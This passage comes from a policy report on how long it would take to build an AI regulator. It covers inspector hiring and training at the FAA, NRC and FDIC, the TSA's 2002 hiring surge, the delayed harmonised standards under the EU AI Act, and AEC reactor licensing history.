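Using an existing agency saves much more time if it already employs people who can do the work. Suppose it can transfer enough examiners as soon as the law passes, at year 2, and retrain them in six months. They would be ready at year 2.5, but the standards would not be finished until year 4, even if work on them also began when the law passed. The critical path would then run through the standards, so transferring more staff would save no more time. The CFPB was close to this position when it took over supervising large banks.

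An AI regulator is more likely to resemble the 5.5-year case, because few agencies employ people who can evaluate a frontier model. A government can move these people from a testing body to a regulator, as ControlAI proposes, but the testing body then has to replace them. Using an existing agency also doesn't shorten the political stages. The agency still needs a law to compel companies to do anything new, and ministers still have to support it the first time it refuses a powerful company.

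## Recruiting and training inspectors and examiners

An agency that can't transfer enough examiners from elsewhere has to recruit and train its own. In the first section's invented example, hiring and training took 3.5 of the 6.5 years. Filling a US federal post takes about three months on average, but the recruit may then need one to five years of training before working alone.

### From vacancy to independent work

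In 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 4,000 aviation safety inspectors, who check that airlines, repair shops and aircraft makers follow the safety rules. Before the FAA can hire another inspector, it needs money for the post and permission to fill it, and there is no standard time for this step. In 2025, presidential directives froze most federal hiring and told agencies to plan for one recruit for every four people who left.

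Official hiring times leave out any such wait because they are counted from when a manager asks to fill the post. Personnel staff then write and publish the advertisement, screen the applications and give the manager a list of candidates to interview. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) put the average time from the manager's request to an accepted offer at 55 days, with another 46 days before the recruit started work, for a total of 101 days. GAO OIG found that GAO, the federal auditor, took about 103 days to fill its own most important posts in the 2024 financial year. Starr's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* gives a more recent government-wide average of 87 days, against a target of 80.

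Some candidates wait much longer than average for clearance. Would-be air traffic controllers must pass a psychological screening, and those who need a second evaluation have recently waited more than two years for the result. In August 2024, about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates the FAA was processing needed a second evaluation. A top secret clearance, which some AI testing work requires, took about eight months in early 2025.

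In their first year, new FAA inspectors spend an average of 168 hours on online courses and 448 hours in a classroom, or about 15 weeks of full-time study, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020). They also learn each task on the job. For example, they study how to inspect an aircraft cabin, watch a colleague do it, and then do it themselves. They may not carry out official inspections until a manager has checked their training record and issued a credential. The FAA aims for inspectors to work independently by the end of their first year. If it meets that goal, an inspector is ready about 15 months after the manager's request.

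One year is short for this kind of work, and is possible partly because the recruits already know aircraft. People join the FAA's safety staff at an average age of 46, according to the agency's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*.

### What "qualified" means

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, trainees combine private study, courses and supervised work, then usually take an oral examination. Inspectors who check that plants can account for their nuclear material may need more than two years to qualify, according to *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025), by the NRC's office of inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency. The auditors chose 148 people whose posts required particular qualifications and found that 41 of them, more than a quarter, were still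 training to qualify for the posts they held. Managers could produce no record for another seven. The auditors picked the sample partly for risk, so it may not represent the whole agency.

Bank examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, train for three years, according to FDIC OIG's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). They then earn a commission, which allows them to lead a bank examination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau inherited its first examiners but later had trouble training enough of its own. Its inspector general found in 2017 that managers may have pushed people through parts of the commissioning programme before they were ready, because the bureau needed more examiners (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB Watchdog*, 2017).

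Air traffic controllers are not inspectors, but auditors have studied their training in unusual detail. Estimates of its length still differ. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) gives two to six years from application to full certification. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) found that the process can average more than five years, counting only from the provisional job offer. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* allows two to three years for training. The time depends heavily on how complex the airspace is where the trainee is placed. Trainees spend only three to five months at the FAA academy, and most of the rest of their training is supervised practice. The technicians who maintain the air traffic equipment take two years on average, according to the FAA's *Airway Transportation Systems Specialist Workforce Plan 2026*.

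| Profession | Time to qualify | Counted from | "Qualified" means | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation safety inspector | 1 year (a goal) | First day | Holds the credential for official inspections | GAO |
| Air traffic technician | 2 years on average | Start of training | Has the initial certifications | FAA |
| Nuclear material inspector | Can exceed 2 years | Start of training | Has finished the programme, usually with an oral examination | NRC OIG |
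| Bank examiner (FDIC) | 3 years | Start of training | Can lead a bank examination | FDIC OIG |
| Air traffic controller | 2 to 6 years | Application | Certified for every position at one facility | GAO |

Patent examiners and FDA drug reviewers are harder to fit into the table. New patent examiners handle applications from early on, but a senior colleague has to sign their decisions. They need several years of promotions before they can grant or refuse a patent alone. Drug reviewers are often doctors, chemists or statisticians who trained long before they joined the FDA. Team leaders and division heads check and sign their work, so reviewers don't become qualified on a particular date.

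### The staffing formula

An agency can estimate its future experienced staff with simple arithmetic:

*experienced staff next year = experienced staff now + recruits who finish training − experienced staff who leave*

Suppose an agency keeps all 100 of its posts filled. Training takes two years, and ten people leave each year, all of them experienced. The agency therefore hires ten recruits a year, and at any time it has 20 trainees and 80 experienced staff. Each year ten trainees finish training and replace the ten people who leave, so the number of experienced staff stays at 80.

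Experienced staff also have to teach the trainees. If each trainee takes up a quarter of a colleague's time, 20 trainees take up the equivalent of five experienced staff. That leaves 75 for casework, even though the agency has no vacancies.

Now suppose that a backlog builds up and the government pays for 50 more posts, which the agency fills at once.

| | Experienced | In training | Experienced staff time spent on training | Left for casework |
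|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 80 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| First two years | 80 | 70 | 17.5 | 62.5 |
| Long run, at 150 posts | 120 | 30 | 7.5 | 112.5 |

For two years the agency has 50% more staff than before but does a sixth less casework. A minister who judges the expansion after 18 months will think it has failed. The agency could keep up its casework by hiring more slowly, but then it would take longer to reach full strength.

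A new agency is in a worse position because it starts with nobody to train recruits. Suppose it borrows ten experienced people who do nothing but train. They can train 40 recruits in two years, during which the agency decides no cases. It then has 50 experienced staff, who can train the remaining 50 by the end of year four. This assumes that nobody leaves and that the ten people on loan stay for all four years.

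GAO tracked people with no previous experience who applied to become air traffic controllers between 2017 and 2022. By 2024, about 43% of those who started at the academy were no longer controllers or trainees. At that rate, the 100-post agency would need to hire 17 or 18 people a year to replace ten.

The FAA's forecast shows that a hiring surge can do little to increase the number of qualified staff in the first few years. The agency plans to hire 6,900 air traffic controllers from 2026 to 2028, but it expects the number of fully certified controllers to rise by only 618, from 10,694 to 11,312. Most of the recruits will replace people who leave or will still be in training at the end of 2028.

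The FAA names training capacity as the main limit on growth in its controller workforce. Nearly all the teachers at its academy are retired controllers working for a contractor, and the National Academies found that too few retired controllers are willing to teach. Retired controllers also can't supervise trainees who are directing real aircraft, because they don't know the current practice at that site. Working controllers have to do that, and understaffed towers and centres are reluctant to spare any to teach at the academy as well.

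In the 2025 financial year, the FAA lost more aviation safety inspectors (424) than it hired (338). AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reports that a third of the posts were vacant in the office that oversees United Airlines. Fortune (2026) reported that the FAA did some of its inspections of United virtually when it lacked the staff or travel money to visit.

### Fifty thousand airport screeners in a year

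The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is the standard example of a government hiring very quickly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines paid private companies to screen passengers. A law enacted on 19 November 2001 created the TSA and gave it one year to put federal screeners in every commercial airport. The TSA hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline for passenger screening at more than 400 airports.

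Training was short enough to make this possible. The law required 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of supervised work, so a recruit could be ready within three weeks. An aviation safety inspector spends six times as long in courses alone. Screeners follow a written procedure to check X-ray images or search bags, and they pass doubtful cases to a supervisor. Recruits needed only a high school diploma or some relevant experience, and many had done the same job for the private companies. Congress also let the TSA set its own terms of employment, outside the normal civil service rules.

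The TSA paid a contractor to do much of the recruitment, and the contract's cost grew from $104 million to about $740 million. Many screeners started work before investigators had finished checking their backgrounds. By mid-2003 the TSA had dismissed about 1,200 of them because of what the checks found, including criminal convictions. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that trainees learning to screen baggage had seen most of the questions on their final test before taking it. GAO reported in September 2003 that the TSA had not fully developed its refresher courses or its training for supervisors, and had little information on how well screeners detected dangerous objects.

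A few airports had kept private screeners as a trial, and in April 2004 the inspector general told Congress that they and the TSA's screeners performed about equally poorly. The TSA had deployed 50,000 screeners on time but had not shown that they found more weapons than the people they replaced.

An AI regulator could use the TSA's method for narrow tasks, such as checking that a company has submitted every required document. The method would not work for judging whether a developer's safety tests are any good, because no written procedure covers that and there is no pool of experienced supervisors to handle the doubtful cases.

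### Hiring AI specialists

AI specialists need less technical training than most recruits, but they are much harder to attract. The main US federal pay scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025 and $197,200 in 2026. Research engineers at the leading AI companies often earned at least twice that, including shares. Companies offered the most sought-after researchers far more. In June 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, including an allowance on top of normal civil service pay. This is high for the British government but well below what companies pay.

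Governments can't match these salaries, so they mostly try to hire faster or offer shorter-term posts. Direct-hire authority lets a US agency appoint a qualified applicant without the usual ranking of candidates. The federal personnel office approved it for AI posts across government at the end of 2023. The FAA gained a similar power for safety inspectors in 2025, and offers some of them $25,000 to take jobs in hard-to-staff locations. Direct hiring can save weeks, but it won't win over candidates who have turned down the salary.

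Fellowships and secondments bring in people for a year or two. The US Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025, aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. Companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta will also lend employees and guarantee their jobs when they return, according to PYMNTS's *OSTP Official Lays Out Details on White House AI Initiatives* (2026).

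By the staffing formula, a 100-post agency staffed entirely on two-year terms would lose 50 people each year. If each recruit took six months to learn the law and the agency's procedures, 25 would be in training at any time, leaving 75 fully trained. If the job took two years to learn, everyone would leave just as they qualified. Short terms therefore suit a testing body that needs people who already know how to evaluate models. They suit a licensing regulator less well, because its examiners also have to learn how to write decisions that survive an appeal. Borrowing staff from companies adds a conflict of interest, for example when someone who will soon return to Meta judges Meta's models or those of its competitors.

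The US government also lost technologists in 2025. In March it closed 18F, a team of software specialists who helped other agencies, and it dismissed or pushed out staff elsewhere. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Democrats raised the loss of nearly 500 federal technology employees and objected to a proposed $325 million cut to NIST, the parent of the US AI testing body. Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked how the government could recruit for the Tech Force when the firings had made technologists nervous about government jobs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that companies had committed to the programme in a way they had not before, and that the proposed budgets kept AI funding steady.

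The companies' promise that people can return reduces the risk for those on loan, but not for people considering a career in government, who are the ones who would stay long enough to train others. New recruits have particular reason to worry, because federal employees on probation have few rights of appeal and are the easiest to dismiss.

### Whether AI tools can shorten the process

AI could save time in hiring, training or casework, but there is little evidence so far for any of these. Starr's office has told agencies how they may use AI to screen applications, but he gives no figure for time saved. He also complains that many agencies have been too cautious to use it, so AI probably explains little of the fall in average hiring time from 101 to 87 days.

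The best-documented reductions in hiring time come from reorganising the work. The FAA used to process each year's air traffic controller applicants as a single group, so everyone waited for the slowest. In 2025 it began to move applicants forward as soon as they passed each stage, which shortened hiring by more than four months in some cases. It also used ordinary automation for some eligibility checks that staff had done by hand as part of a process lasting six to eight weeks.

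In June 2025, the NRC changed its training programme for resident inspectors, who work full-time at a nuclear plant. Trainees now take few compulsory courses and qualify by showing a panel that they can do the job, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025). An AI tutor might help more under these rules than under a fixed three-year programme, because a trainee who learns faster can qualify sooner.

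The boldest claim about AI for casework came from the FDA. When it announced an AI assistant for its reviewers in May 2025, one official said the assistant had done in minutes work that used to take three days. That July, FDA employees told CNN that it sometimes made up studies. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither account is a good guide to what the tools can do now. Agencies also lack measurements of how much such support helps their staff. The US patent office, for example, has tried several ways to help its examiners with complicated new technology, but GAO (2025) found that it does not track whether these efforts made a difference.

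If AI speeds up casework, an agency will need fewer examiners for the same number of cases, but it will still need people who can spot errors in confidently worded AI drafts. Examiners have traditionally learned to do this by working through routine cases under supervision, and an agency would hand those cases to AI first.

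## Writing technical standards, and the delay under the EU AI Act

Trained examiners need standards to check products against. The hypothetical regulator in the first section wrote its standards in two years, while it was hiring and training. The European Union has found writing standards much harder. Its AI Act was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but by then only one of the main standards had been published. Legislators postponed the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

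### From a legal phrase to a test

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include software that sorts job applications, to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robust sorting software should not reject a good candidate over a spelling mistake or an unusual page layout. To check this, one inspector could change the layout of 1,000 applications and find that 40 drop off the shortlist. A second inspector could add spelling mistakes instead and find that 90 drop off. Article 15 sets no test or pass mark, so the company can argue that both inspectors used the wrong method, and a judge would struggle to say who was right.

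A technical standard settles such choices in advance. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that standards for the Act must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. It said their tests must also be reproducible, so that two laboratories checking the same product should get the same result.

If a standard passes this review, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may instead prove compliance some other way. So the law can bind companies before any standards exist, but each company then has to devise its own tests without knowing whether the authorities will accept them.

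### How a standard gets written

Most harmonised standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. Someone proposes a standard and the members vote on whether to start. A working group of experts writes a draft, which goes out for public comment and a first vote. The committee must then decide on every comment, including those from countries that voted in favour. After a second vote, on the final text, the standard is published. CEN's target times add up to about two years:

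| Stage | What happens | Months after the project is registered |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | A working group writes the text | 0 to 8 |
| Editing and translation | Staff edit the draft and national bodies translate it | 8 to 11.5 |
| Public enquiry | Anyone can comment, and members vote | 11.5 to 14.5 |
| Comment resolution | The committee decides on each comment and revises the text | 14.5 to 22.5 |
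| Preparing the final text | Staff get the revised draft ready for the vote | 22.5 to 23.5 |
| Formal vote | Members accept or reject the final text | From 23.5 |

The committee may skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well and led to no technical changes, according to CEN's instructions for the enquiry.

Harmonised standards usually take longer than this. In 2024, drafting took an average of 3.1 years for standards that began in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on international ones, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*. Before drafting, the Commission took an average of 1.7 years to prepare and adopt its formal request for a standard. Offering, reviewing and citing the finished standard took another 1.2 years on average. The Commission puts the average for the whole process at 6.1 years.

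The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. In ISO's planning chart, everything after the first full draft takes about 13 months on both the 24-month and 36-month tracks, so the extra year on the longer track is all drafting time. Shorter votes and faster translation therefore help only a little if the experts can't agree on a draft.

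### JTC 21 and its deadlines

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. In May 2023, with the Act still under negotiation, the Commission asked them for standards by April 2025. That left 23 months to develop the standards, which takes 37 months on average.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the amount of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. The Commission also considered whether JTC 21 could use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI, for the Act's rules on quality management. It decided against this because the two had different aims and ideas of risk. The standard is largely about helping an organisation meet its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to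 protect other people's health, safety and rights.

Euronews (2025) reported in April that the work would run into 2026. The Commission soon replaced its request with one based on the final Act, and set a new deadline of August 2026. Companies were due to start complying that same month, so they would have had no time to adapt even if JTC 21 had met it. By September 2025 JTC 21 was forecasting its first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

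On 30 September, the boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects outside the Commission's request, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. In October they told it to form a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, leaving any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the end of 2026 as the new target.

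Several of the key people involved opposed the change, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). Committee members warned that it could undermine consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025) by the law firm CMS. They were partly concerned about fairness, because a trade union or consumer group that had spent years in the working groups would now see some drafts only at the final comment stage.

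The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, did go through a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, 38 months after the first request, which is almost exactly the average drafting time. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission took three months to do this instead of the usual 1.2 years, which suggests that it can review standards quickly when it has followed the drafting closely.

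EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission had cited under the Act by early December 2026. It covers how a company organises its work, such as who keeps which records and how staff control changes to a system, but it sets no limit on how many job applications may drop off the shortlist. In July the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, bias, datasets, human oversight and the accuracy of computer vision were still drafts, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government.

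### Who blames what

Commission officials attributed the delay largely to a shortage of technical experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). In a presentation to national officials, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 said that plenty of experts had joined but many had never written a standard. It added that the subject was complex, nobody had written such standards before, and reaching consensus took time. Both accounts can be true, because a committee can have many members and still have too few who know both machine learning and how to draft a standard.

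CEN-CENELEC blames the Commission for much of the time that harmonised standards generally take. It points out that ordinary European standards, which skip the Commission's checks, take only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. This suggests that the checks add time, but harmonised standards may also be harder to write, because companies care more about a text with legal force. Among standards that began in Europe, harmonised ones take only about half a year longer than ordinary ones.

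The AI standards are late partly because work on them started late. The Commission requested them two years after it proposed the Act, and JTC 21 then had to work from a bill that was still changing. Waiting for the final Act would have given the committee a stable text but delayed the start by another year. The Building Safety Regulator had the same problem when its staff designed services before the detailed regulations were settled.

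The science was also unsettled. International committees have published standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but in July 2026 their main series on testing AI was still in development. A committee can't write an accepted test for bias in hiring software if researchers still disagree about what to measure. It can write a vaguer standard, which is easier to agree on but leaves companies and inspectors to argue about the test later.

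### Postponing the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Agent Liability EU explains that, under this proposal, the rules would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with final dates that applied even if they were not. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

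Companies that must obey the Act also help write its standards, so they would have a reason to work slowly if the law could not start until the standards were finished. Fixed dates avoid this problem, but the EU may face the same choice again in late 2027 if the drafts are still not ready.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the postponement by citing delays in writing standards and appointing national authorities. It argues that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs significantly, and that without standards, countries might have interpreted the rules differently. Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026) reports that banks, which use AI to decide who gets credit, welcomed the extra time.

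Foxxe Labs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026* reported that civil society groups had warned the delay would weaken oversight of AI at a critical time. People wrongly rejected by hiring software will go without the Act's high-risk protections for at least 16 more months. Even after the new date, a company may keep selling a model it sold before then without meeting the high-risk rules, unless it significantly changes the design. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready on time.

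By the summer of 2026 the EU had little choice but to delay. No standards had been cited and many national authorities were not yet in place, so keeping the old date would have led to a lot of paperwork and little enforcement. But legislators could have foreseen the problem. Counting from the request in May 2023, average drafting and citation times would have had the standards ready in about September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates. The original timetable required JTC 21 to work far faster than usual on an especially difficult subject.

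### When there are too few testers

A company may also have to wait for a tester after the rules are finished. In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter law on medical devices, after a French company was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone. For most devices that carry more than a low risk, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to check products. The new law required existing notified bodies to apply for designation again, under tougher conditions.

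The first notified body qualified in January 2019. The law was due to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it for a year because of the pandemic. When it did apply, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. Certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers more time, until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. There were about 50 notified bodies by 2025, eight years after the law was adopted.

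The AI Act depends less on outside testers, because most companies selling systems for listed uses such as hiring can check their own products. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the exception on that list. Their makers must use an outside tester, known as a notified body, unless they follow harmonised standards, so late standards would also mean more work for these bodies.

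The greater risk is with medical devices that contain AI. From August 2028, the notified bodies that assess these devices will also have to check the AI requirements, a few months before the last of the extended medical-device deadlines. The Digital Omnibus lets a notified body apply once for designation under both laws, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. This saves paperwork, but the notified body must still find people who understand both medical devices and machine learning.

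### Faster substitutes

CEN and CENELEC are trying to shorten the normal process. From late 2026 they will cut formal votes to four weeks and start enquiries before the translations are finished. From early 2027 experts may begin drafting while members are still voting on whether to approve the project, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. Publication straight after a successful enquiry will become the normal route. These changes could save months, but they don't resolve the committee's technical disagreements.

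A code of practice can be much quicker to write than a technical standard. In the autumn of 2024, the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code for general-purpose models. Nearly 1,000 people took part, and the code was ready in July 2025, two months late but after about ten months' work. The experts could settle disputes themselves, without needing 34 national bodies to agree.

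In exchange, the code has less legal force. A company can cite it to show how it meets its obligations, but the authorities do not have to presume compliance, as they would with a harmonised standard. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Parts of the code also need explanation. In October 2026, more than a year after the code came out, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of the code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The study includes a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarifying.

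The Commission can also issue guidance, and in February 2026 it said it might do so to fill gaps left by the missing standards. Guidance is quick to change, but it doesn't bind the courts or give companies a presumption of compliance.

The Act provides a stronger alternative called common specifications, which the Commission can write itself if standards are late or inadequate. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance. This would avoid the need for consensus in a private committee, and might also answer some complaints about secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see whom its experts worked for. The Commission replied that, in a survey, more than half the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent.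 The Ombudsman called for more openness in November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

But the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write common specifications, and would reconsider only if the finished standards proved inadequate. It values the industry's knowledge and wants companies to accept the standards. To write specifications itself, it would also need many more technical staff. A dozen officials from several units reviewed the drafts in February 2025, and writing the tests from scratch would take far more work from the kind of specialists that JTC 21 already lacks.

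## US reactor licensing: matching staff to applications

When the United States began licensing private reactors in the 1950s, it had few technical standards to judge them by. Engineers were still trying out several kinds of reactor, so government reviewers assessed each application individually. That worked while there were only a few applications. Then power companies ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and the reviewers fell behind. Forty years later, the regulator increased its staff by about a third to prepare for another wave of applications, but companies built hardly any of the proposed reactors.

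### The 1954 Act and the two-step licence

Until 1954 the federal government had a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build and run reactors, mainly because officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. The act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, concludes that one agency could not do all three well. In 1955 Willard Libby, one of the AEC's five commissioners, worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

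A company needed a construction permit to build a plant and an operating licence to run it. For the permit, the AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the site and the safety analysis. The commissioners could grant the permit before the company had finished the design if they had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not put the public at undue risk. When the plant was complete, the staff reviewed it again before the AEC issued the operating licence.

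This let companies start building while researchers were still working on safety questions. But by the second review a company had already paid for the plant, so refusing the licence would be much harder than refusing the permit.

### The permit near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had far less experience with fast breeders than with water-cooled reactors, and the advisory committee told the commissioners privately that it did not have enough information to be confident the reactor could run there safely.

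Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, told Congress in June that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August, although his staff had not finished reviewing the application. The AEC refused the governor of Michigan's request for the advisory committee's report. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, adding the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he thought waiting might delay a very important programme.

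The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked its staff whether a separate agency should regulate safety. The staff advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for a body that only regulated. In 1957 Congress instead required the advisory committee to review every application and publish its advice, and required the AEC to hold public hearings. Two of the Detroit reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted in an accident. No radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a history from a think tank that favours more nuclear power.

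### Fifty-one orders in two years

In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to attract other customers. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and orders soon exceeded the manufacturers' most optimistic forecasts. Power companies ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Walker and Wellock count four orders in 1965, while Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, counts seven. Annual orders therefore grew nearly eightfold in two years by the first count, or more than fourfold by the second.

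Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%:

- staff: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 times the 1965 level
- cases: 1 + 6 = 7 times the 1965 level
- cases per employee: 7 ÷ 1.5 = about 4.7 times the 1965 level

Longstreth and colleagues describe the growth in caseload as sixfold, which would make it four times as many cases per employee.

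Sources also differ on how much longer companies had to wait. Walker and Wellock say the average time to process a construction permit rose from about one year in 1965 to more than 18 months in 1970. Longstreth and his co-authors report an increase from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. The most likely explanation is that Walker and Wellock count only the AEC staff's review, while Longstreth and his co-authors count the time until the company had its permit, including any public hearing.

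The AEC had 32 engineers reviewing applications in 1964 and more than twice as many by the end of 1967. But from 1968, budget cuts and limits on federal hiring almost stopped the growth, just after the largest reactor orders. In 1969 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, personally asked President Nixon for money to hire more regulators, with little success.

Regulation was also a low priority inside the AEC, which in 1971 had 540 regulatory staff out of a workforce of about 7,000. Walker writes that other offices saw an advantage in keeping the regulators few, isolated and overworked, because a zealous safety staff might interfere with their programmes.

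### Why bigger reactors took longer to review

The applications were also getting harder to review. Before the boom, the largest American reactors in operation produced about 200 megawatts. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors larger than the 515-megawatt one at Oyster Creek, and 28 of these were between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. Manufacturers were designing larger reactors without waiting to see how the smaller plants performed.

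A larger reactor produces more heat after it shuts down. In small plants, reviewers relied on the containment building, a strong shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that containment might not hold in large plants if the emergency cooling failed. Reviewers therefore had to be confident that the cooling would work, but they had hardly any test results. The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but the project kept falling behind, partly because the AEC moved safety research money to fast breeder reactors.

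More reviewers could have shortened the queue, but the missing experiments would still have had to be done. Safety research was therefore on the critical path, in the first section's sense, along with hiring and training.

Imperfect applications and opponents' challenges added to the licensing staff's work. Peter Morris, who ran the licensing division, told an industry meeting in November 1967 that his staff could issue a permit in seven months if the application was perfect and nobody contested it, but that he had never seen a perfect application. Longstreth and his co-authors counted nine major challenges at public hearings in 1970, up from one in 1966.

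The staff's reviews took only about 50% longer, which is surprising because each employee had nearly five times as many cases, and the cases were harder. Each employee must have been completing much more work or examining each plant less closely. The caseload figure combines permits with inspections, so it doesn't show which.

### Separating safety from promotion

In 1961 the AEC had its regulatory staff report directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran its other programmes. In 1963 the staff moved to a building 18 miles from headquarters, mainly because headquarters was short of space. In 1970 Seaborg and Harold Price, the head of regulation, remarked that the AEC had been saying since 1955 that a separate regulatory agency might be appropriate "in five or ten years".

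In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. They heated the core, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model was very different from a real reactor, whose core was 12 feet long, so the tests did not prove that real cooling systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress while it rushed out interim rules.

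The interim rules came out in June 1971 and satisfied few critics. The AEC then held hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The hearings revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the interim rules were good enough. The final rule made small but important changes. Separately, a federal court ruled in July 1971 that the AEC was neglecting its duty to assess environmental effects. Longstreth and his co-authors estimate that complying with the ruling added about two years to pending licensing decisions.

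By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to split the AEC, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*. Critics did not trust an agency that promoted nuclear power to regulate its safety, while President Nixon wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress had first considered a split in 1956, 18 years before the law passed. The NRC opened only 100 days after the signing because it took over the AEC's regulatory staff and most of their work.

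### What Three Mile Island revealed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instruments confused the operators, who cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and very little radiation escaped.

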